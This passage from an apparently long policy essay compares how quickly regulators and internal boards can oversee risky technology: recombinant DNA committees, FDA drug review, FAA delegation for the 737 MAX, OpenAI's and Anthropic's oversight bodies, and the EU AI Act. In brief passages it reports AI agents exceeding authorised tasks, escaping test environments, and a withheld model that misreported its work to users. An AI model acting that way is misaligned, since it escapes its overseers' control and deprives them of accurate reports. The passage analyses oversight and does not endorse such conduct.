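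| Revision time | About a year for one change after Gelsinger's death; more than a year for the current rewrite | About 7 years until the 2024 policy | Review and update at least every 4 years |
| Power to hold back | Approval of trials until the mid-1990s, then advice | Advice to the funding agency, which could refuse money | Ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work |

If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about two-thirds during a 90-day review. They double 12 times in four years, so a policy that officials revisited only every four years would be badly out of date.

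### How much of this carries over to AI

Admirers of Asilomar point out that scientists stopped before anyone was hurt, wrote rules, and relaxed them when the evidence justified it. The timing supports their view. Taking two years to set up oversight did little harm because scientists held off on the most worrying experiments for the first seven months, then agreed at Asilomar to keep postponing some of them. The pause in pathogen research also gave slow institutions time to catch up, though less efficiently.

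Critics reply that the hazard of recombinant DNA proved small. This weakens the case as evidence that committees can prevent disasters, since there may have been none to prevent. It doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody could have known this in 1974 and seven months was a short delay for the chance to learn more. But the low hazard made later oversight much easier. Each year without an accident was a reason to loosen the rules, so the committee's workload could shrink as the field grew. If each generation of AI models is more dangerous than the last, overseers will have to tighten their rules while the companies they oversee are growing, which the recombinant DNA committee never had to do.

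The 1974 pause also came before the technique had any commercial use. People who now propose pausing AI are asking companies to give up revenue and possibly their lead over competitors.

Federal funding gave the biology committees most of their power, and sometimes extended their oversight to research the rules did not cover. Private gene therapy developers often submitted their trials voluntarily, partly because they wanted to work with hospitals and universities that had to comply because they took NIH money. As a result, very few trials avoided the committee's initial review. A frontier AI company can train and use a model without a partner bound by such funding conditions.

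Even in biology, the gap in oversight of private research has remained open for half a century. Congress considered closing it in the 1970s, and the government's biosecurity advisers recommended in 2016 that oversight apply regardless of who funds the research. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, though failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

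## Drug and aircraft approval

Makers of medicines and airliners are subject to oversight even when they pay for their own research. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and airlines may not fly a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. A slow review therefore keeps the product off the market.

Delays in approval can also hurt patients who need the drug. When approval is required before sale, a slow regulator therefore harms people deprived of a good product rather than people exposed to a dangerous one. This tradeoff is worthwhile when bad products do severe or irreversible harm, but not when most products are safe and valuable.

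The default when a regulator runs out of time also matters. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. Congress reversed this in 1962, and a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. An AI law with a 60-day review could follow either rule, but an understaffed regulator would give much less protection under the 1938 rule.

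### Fees and deadlines for drug reviews

From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the FDA complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about which drugs it rejected (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012). Between 1985 and 1992, approval took about 31 months on average (Congressional Research Service, *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992*).

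That act was a bargain in which companies would pay fees, and the FDA would spend them on reviewing drugs and commit to performance goals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2007) says that the FDA had wanted this revenue for over 20 years and that industry dropped its opposition in return for the goals. A history by Woodcock and Junod on the FDA's website suggests the agency was less keen, since as late as 1983 its planning office was repeating doubts about fees that it had held for three decades. Once the parties agreed, the plan moved quickly. The New York Times reported it in August 1992, and the FDA's *Appendix A*, a list of the early goals, dates the power to collect fees to 2 July 1993.

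The FDA promised to act on 90% of applications on time. The limit was six months for "priority" drugs, which appear to offer a significant advance on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. The 1997 renewal cut the standard limit to 10 months. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its reviewers.

GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) reports that review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300 between 1993 and 2001, and that the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 to 6 for priority drugs. Approval times for biologics, which are medicines made from living material, fluctuated without clearly falling. Fees and staff may not explain all of the improvement, because the FDA said in 1995 that companies were also sending better applications.

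The goals covered the time to a review action, not necessarily to approval. The FDA could meet a deadline by sending an "approvable" letter, which said it would approve the drug once the company resolved certain problems. The company then had to resubmit, which started another review. GAO found that the share of standard applications approved in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from about 13 months to 20. An AI testing body with a two-week target could similarly meet it by sending a list of questions.

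The FDA sped up drug reviews partly by drawing resources from its other programs. The agency had to maintain its own spending on drug reviews to collect the fees, and Congress did not fund several years of pay rises. Staff for everything else, including food and medical devices, fell from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000, and the FDA inspected fewer device manufacturers.

Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports*, the president signed the latest renewal on 30 September 2022, one day before the start of the fiscal year it was meant to fund. The current authority runs out on 30 September 2027. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2026), warns that without renewal the FDA would be unable to collect fees that fund a substantial share of its drug reviews. The schedule gives everyone a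 regular chance to change the goals, but it also requires the regulator to negotiate its budget with the companies it regulates.

### Whether the deadlines made drugs less safe

The simplest test is whether the FDA later had to withdraw more drugs. GAO found that 1.56% of drugs approved between 1993 and 1996 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those approved between 1997 and 2000. But over all eight years, the rate was 3.47%, only slightly above the 3.10% for the eight years before the fees. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to show a real increase, which seems fair.

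Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, compared drugs approved just before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times. The FDA pointed out errors in his first study, published in March 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a "black box" warning on the label, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Carpenter replied that the FDA's own records had missed black-box warnings too. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, told reporters that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready", according to CTV News.

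The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues showed that the deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped about twelvefold. There was no such peak before the 1992 law. The researchers also followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are rare, so the second figure is probably much less certain than it looks.

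Perhaps reviewers take longer over drugs with worrying data. Such drugs would reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter's team adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and its priority status, but Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say in *Time Enough for Safety* that the team left out obvious confounding factors and that its data contained clear errors. With cleaned data and added controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had already disputed the 2008 study, so both sides had taken positions beforehand.

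Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this dispute by comparing drugs by the month they were approved. Regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months, although no formal deadline falls then. These drugs had about 20% more reported adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union, though the US estimate was only borderline statistically significant. Drugs whose reviews were due in December did not look worse, as they should have if companies were saving risky drugs for that month. Still, drugs get more reports when more people take them, and the researchers could adjust for this only in the US data.

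Hurried approval therefore seems likely to cause some harm, but how much is unsettled. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review leads to at least 1,400 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients gained from getting drugs earlier, so it does not follow that deadlines are a mistake. They suggest giving drugs approved during a rush a second look before final clearance, which would preserve most of the speed. AI testers could likewise re-examine models they tested in a hurry.

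### How the FAA relies on manufacturers' staff

The FAA has never had enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft, so for decades it has let manufacturers' employees make many of the checks. Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers who reported to its own staff. Under a newer one, called Organization Designation Authorization, it delegates authority to the company, which manages the employees who act for the regulator. The FAA proposed this arrangement in 2004 and authorised Boeing to use it in 2009. Boeing eventually had about 1,500 people in this role, overseen by an FAA office of about 45. The best argument for delegation is that flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA practised it.

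Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016, during certification. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS and been too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

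In September 2020, a US House committee described how this happened. In 2013, Boeing staff had discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements.

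Delegation was only part of the problem, because the FAA also had ample power to ground the MAX and did not use it in time. After the first crash, the agency's own analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The FAA then grounded the MAX for 20 months.

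Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act still lets manufacturers' employees act for the FAA, but the FAA must approve each one, and companies may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that managers could still affect their pay and layoff ranking.

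The table gives the times for both regulators.

| Measure | Drugs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | 5 years from the first bill to the 1938 law; about 11 months for the user fees | About 5 years from the FAA's proposal to Boeing's authorisation |
| Review time | Goals of 6 or 10 months; median approval times of 6 and 14 months in 2001 | About 5 years for the 737 MAX |
| Revision time | Goals renegotiated every 5 years | 21 months from the second crash to the 2020 law |
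| Power to hold back | Ban on sale until approval | Ban on airline use until certification, and power to ground aircraft later |

### How far AI resembles a drug or an airliner

A ten-month review adds little to the time it takes to develop a drug, because human trials typically last five to ten years. For a frontier model, the review could take longer than training did. If time horizons double every four months, they grow more than fivefold in ten months, so a model would be well behind the frontier by the time the regulator approved it. The developer could also keep training successors during the review, so the public would be using older, better-examined models while the company used much more capable ones internally.

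The FDA can also rely on tests whose meaning is largely agreed on. A company may ask the agency to assess a trial's design in advance, and under the 1997 goals the agency had 45 days to answer. Both sides can then know what would count as success before they see the result. There is no comparable agreed test for an AI model.

An approved drug has a stated purpose and dose, and the FDA weighs its risks against the benefits for the patients it is meant to treat. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, so a regulator would have to decide which ones to examine. Doctors and patients do not always use drugs correctly, and GAO says that the FDA withdrew some drugs partly for this reason. But a pharmacist can still refuse to dispense a drug, while a user can put a released model to a new purpose by typing a request.

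Drugs and aircraft mostly stay the same while the regulator examines them, and companies have to report important changes afterwards. In 2001, FDA staff reviewed 2,069 notices of manufacturing changes, compared with 101 applications for new drugs and biologics. Developers revise AI models often, so most of an AI regulator's work might similarly consist of deciding which updates matter. The 737 MAX is a warning because Boeing changed the plane's software during certification and the FAA depended on Boeing to explain the change. Advocates of aviation-style testing for AI would have to solve that problem for products that are almost entirely software.

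Approval before sale also comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face hack. Drug law therefore regulates trials too. A company must notify the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". A similar rule for AI would require a developer to notify a regulator before internal deployment. Even at the four-month rate, time horizons would grow by only about a fifth in 30 days, but the regulator would have to judge the model with far less evidence than the FDA has when it approves a drug.

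## Councils and boards inside AI companies

People inside an AI company have much of the evidence that an outside regulator would lack. They can see a model while it is still in training, and they can stop work on it without a new law. Several companies have therefore set up councils, boards or trusts to check their own decisions. Some of these bodies can only advise, while others can halt a release. It is often hard to find out whether those with the power to halt a release have ever used it.

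### Google's two early attempts

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board. Google never published the board members' names. Outsiders couldn't tell what the board examined or whether it stopped anything, so they had no way to hold Google to the promise.

Google's next attempt was an external advisory council, which it announced publicly in March 2019. The eight members included several academics, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year for the council to advise on subjects such as facial recognition, but the council could not block a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James's appointment because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and one member withdrew. Google dissolved the council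 nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one, according to Microsoft's statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff then gave the board detailed records of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft separately checked its own products before releasing them.

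Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which draws on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it did.

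Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, discussed the joint board when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not pose a huge risk, but the company needed reliable processes as the technology became more powerful. This seems right, because the board's approval protected the public only if both partners chose to wait for it, and they would have more reason not to wait if the model were more valuable.

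Other accounts suggest that directors and executives could not rely on what they heard about safety reviews. In late 2022, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's directors that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. One director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. AI Directory reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had misled her about a model's safety review, and said she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

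Most of this comes from former insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, so it deserves some caution. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was about whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, not whether the safety board had reviewed particular models.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI's own board had much more formal power than the joint one. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it could fire the chief executive. Its six members in November 2023 were Altman, two other OpenAI executives (Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora).

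The board depended on managers for information. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Sutskever had thought about his concerns for about a year before the directors removed Altman. They said publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with them. According to a copy of the New Yorker's investigation on Readwise, the decision shocked many investors and executives, including those at Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion.

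Altman returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley resigned. Campbell worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the people they replaced. An independent inquiry into the allegations against Altman produced no written report, according to Tech Brew.

OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive but could not make the removal last. Staff could leave and investors could withhold money, and both had reasons to want him back. Google's employees had also got their way in 2019, although they were objecting to a member of the oversight body. Firing the chief executive is also a poor way to deal with a single risky model, because it throws the whole company into crisis. A narrower power to delay a release might be easier to use.

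### A committee that can delay releases

OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, but the first version was weak. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). It began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes, after which it recommended changes to its own structure.

By September 2024 Sam Altman was no longer a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to The Decoder, senior managers would brief the committee on the evaluations of major models, and the committee could act with the full board to delay a release.

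The committee's powers became harder to remove in October 2025, when OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, set conditions before allowing the change. Delaware News (2025) lists the committee's right to demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter said this largely confirmed the committee's existing authority (Fortune, 2025), but OpenAI had now made the commitment to state officials and could not drop it simply by editing a company policy.

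The agreements also require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the corporation's board but may observe its meetings.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. It had also delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review, and he said nobody had objected. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit by legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring, counts this as evidence that OpenAI is complying. Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that any of these bodies has held back a model, but he did not give the details needed to judge how much the delays mattered. The company may not have objected because it respects the committee, or because the delays were too short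 to matter much to it.

The same auditors doubt that the committee can oversee a company of this size. The committee's members are all part-time directors, and the auditors found no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. Apart from Kolter, every member of the nonprofit's board also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had not done so. The two directors it had added sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

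The extent of the committee's power before release is also unclear. Its responsibilities include development, but the states' conditions specifically mention only halting releases. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation, but nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes from test environments.

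### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tries to control who sits on its board instead of giving a committee power over individual releases. In 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members would gradually gain the right to elect most of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its managers and investors.

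By October 2026 the trustees of Anthropic's trust were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies when he joined on 21 October, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* notes that the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

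A vacancy can matter a lot on a small board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) went through Anthropic's seven board seats in early October. Ordinary shareholders had elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one. The trust had the right to fill the other four seats but had filled only three, which left three directors on each side. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so the trust's directors could not outvote the others until it filled the last seat.

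Even a board majority would give the trust only indirect control. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which describes the documents for Anthropic's planned public offering, the trust can elect and remove its own directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive, which the directors would have to do. As far as is publicly known, the trust has never removed a director or delayed a model.

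Anthropic's directors must balance the company's mission against shareholders' financial interests, whereas OpenAI's must ignore those interests in safety decisions. The planned share sale could make this balance harder. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the sale to put more pressure on the company's unusual structure. The proposed share classes would protect that structure from public investors, since the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and the trust would keep its seats. But the share classes would also make the public more dependent on the founders and trustees. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, though loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

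### Who made the decisions of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A February 2026 revision dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The earlier policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so both probably had a part in the revision, and neither prevented it.

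There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's change to its promise to pause. If one company stops while its rivals continue, the most capable models may soon come from the companies that worry least about safety. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise. People outside Anthropic who had counted on the promise had no say in the change.

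After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. It still held back some smaller experiments. In late September, after more reports of agents exceeding their limits, it paused training of its latest models again. OpenAI presented these as company decisions, and it is not publicly known whether Kolter's committee ordered or approved any of them.

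OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out which abilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require, was out of date by September 2026. The company had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. It contained no specific safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "Critical", because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached it for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the framework, but it had to work out protections for Astra before the revision was done.

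Seventeen months is a long time to leave such a document unrevised, because time horizons would grow about 19-fold in that period if they doubled every four months. OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the European Union, but Not For Private Gain considers it weaker. The new framework largely applies to models released outside the company, whereas the older one also covers internal use. It also lacks the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level. OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking the new framework, but the more demanding promises in the older one are harder to enforce.

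On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the difficulty of training a model that stays within limits but does not give up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, which may be related to its tendency to exceed its authorised tasks. Jain gave the public explanation, and OpenAI did not mention a decision by the committee. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI also did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

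### Speed and independence

The table compares the main bodies with company executives, who made most of the visible decisions in 2026.

| Who decides | Set-up time | Review time | Revision time | Power to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 council | Dissolved 9 days after its announcement | Never met | None | None |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | Processes in place in 2021 | No published figure | No published figure | Clearance before release, which Microsoft reportedly bypassed once |
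| OpenAI's safety committee | About 4 months to become independent; 17 months to the agreements with two states | No published figure for a model; 90 days for its first review of company processes | No update to the company's framework for at least 17 months | Can halt a release; has formally requested two delays |
| Anthropic's trust | About 3 years or less to gain the right to a board majority | No set period | Trust agreement not public | Can elect and remove directors |
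| Company executives | None needed | Days or weeks | As fast as they choose | Full control of training and release |

The main argument for relying on insiders is that they can act quickly. OpenAI stopped training runs and cancelled a release within weeks of finding problems, while the FDA's target for a standard drug review is ten months. An outside body would first have had to get access to the model and learn how to test it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), a critic of self-regulation credits OpenAI for the decision. A company that cared only about revenue might have released the model anyway and said nothing about the test results.

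But insiders who see a problem first can misjudge it and fail to act. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the cyber test on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and advised that they did not need to stop it. A part-time committee that relied on the same staff for briefings would probably have heard the same reassurance.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier decision than it might look. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety risk, so customers might have rejected it anyway. A company would find it much harder to hold back a model that customers wanted and that mainly endangered other people, especially if a competitor was about to release a similar one. Jackson argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Giving outsiders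 that responsibility would not require them to act faster than the company. If a regulator had to agree before a training run restarted, insiders could still stop the run within a day, and a slow review would only prolong the pause, as under the 2026 pathogen policy.

No such requirement applied to these decisions, and by early December 2026 US federal policy still depended largely on voluntary measures. President Trump had encouraged the industry's "self-policing", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. In the same report, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, boards will need more expert staff just to maintain their current level of understanding.

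Companies could make their boards much easier to judge without giving up any control. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority, what staff and money it has, and how it learned of safety incidents. Without dates, outsiders cannot tell whether Kolter's two delays lasted days or months. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due soon after October 2026, would be an obvious place to publish this information.

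## The European Union's AI Act

Company boards mostly decide for themselves what to tell outsiders. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI models and fine those that refuse. These powers come from the AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The EU took more than five years to put them in place.

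### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft dealt with AI systems built for specific purposes and, as Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) points out, did not define general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached 100 million users in two months. Lawmakers then had to decide whether to regulate the models behind such products. They were still debating this in the last weeks of negotiation in December 2023, while companies lobbied to keep those models out of the law.

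| Date | Step | Leading models at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act, without rules for general-purpose models | GPT-3, from 2020 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree to include such rules | GPT-4 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4o |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for model developers begin | GPT-5, released five days later |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Mythos Preview |

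The set-up time was therefore about 63 months. Lawmakers took 39 of them to agree on the Act and bring it into force. The other 24 were a deliberate phase-in, with one year for developers to prepare and a second in which the duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them.

Five years is not unusual for a major safety law; the 1938 US drug law took about as long. But few products change as much in that time as AI models did. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6, which was available by the time enforcement began, had a 50% time horizon roughly 200 times that of GPT-4.

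Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness, a news site on EU policy. By then, most users will probably have moved on to newer models.

### Which models the Act covers

The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations (arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, the Commission chose this test because it could not list every ability that makes a model general.

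Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold, poses systemic risk. Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets the criteria or they expect it to. They can estimate the computation before training starts, so they may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the stricter duties still apply if the Commission disagrees.

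Both thresholds count only training, so they miss the ability that newer models gain by computing for longer when someone uses them. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is roughly

training: 6 × N × D

use: 2 × N × T

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and T is the number of tokens it processes or produces when someone uses it. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A 1,000-token answer from that model takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning about a hard problem take a thousand times as many. The model may solve problems with the longer reasoning that it can't solve in a short answer, but its legal status is the same in both cases.

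Further training of existing models causes a similar problem. Under the guidelines, a company that significantly changes the abilities or risks of someone else's model takes on a developer's duties. The suggested test is whether the change used more than a third as much computation as the original training. A company could probably turn a general model into a capable agent with much less.

The largest developers' newest models almost certainly exceed the threshold of 10^25 training operations. The threshold is more likely to miss smaller models that become dangerous below it. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. But somebody has to notice the model first, whereas a training threshold applies before anyone has tested it.

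### What developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

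The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its security measures apply throughout a model's life and range from multi-factor authentication to protection against insiders, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

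Companies that do not sign the code must still obey the Act. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more questions (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Either way, the developer is the first to assess its own model's risks, much as Boeing's staff carried out many checks on the FAA's behalf. This can work if the regulator is able to check the most important assessments.

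### The Commission's powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can require a developer to hand over documents. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer must then provide access to the model, including its source code if necessary. When the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

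A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can trigger an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, under SpringLex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office*. These powers could help a small regulator notice dangers sooner. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, so it had little time to prepare.

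Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Legal commentators disagree about the maximum fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph says it is 1% of turnover, but according to another briefing on Mondaq, the Act allows the full 3%.

The Commission's power to hold back a model is much weaker than the FDA's power over drugs. A company needs no approval before it releases a model in the EU, so the model stays on the market during a slow review. The Commission has to build a case before it can restrict a model, and a recall does not work once the weights are published.

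In practice, the European Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions with developers, which its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls a "first tool of choice". These discussions can be faster than formal steps when a company cooperates, but before August 2026 the Commission had no way to compel a company that did not. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access, although the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed.

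### What the research exemption leaves unseen

The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model is on the market. A model reaches the market when people in the EU can first use it, for example by downloading it or connecting to it online. Planning, training, internal testing and internal deployment usually happen before then.

The Commission does get some information about these stages. Developers have to give notice of large training runs, and the code's security measures cover unreleased models. Asked about Anthropic's cyber models, which were not yet available in the EU, a Commission spokesman pointed to the code's duty to assess and reduce risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. But the Commission might know that a large model was coming without seeing how the company was testing it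 or what the model could do on the company's own network. A developer could use a model internally for months before the Act gave the Commission a clear right to inspect it.

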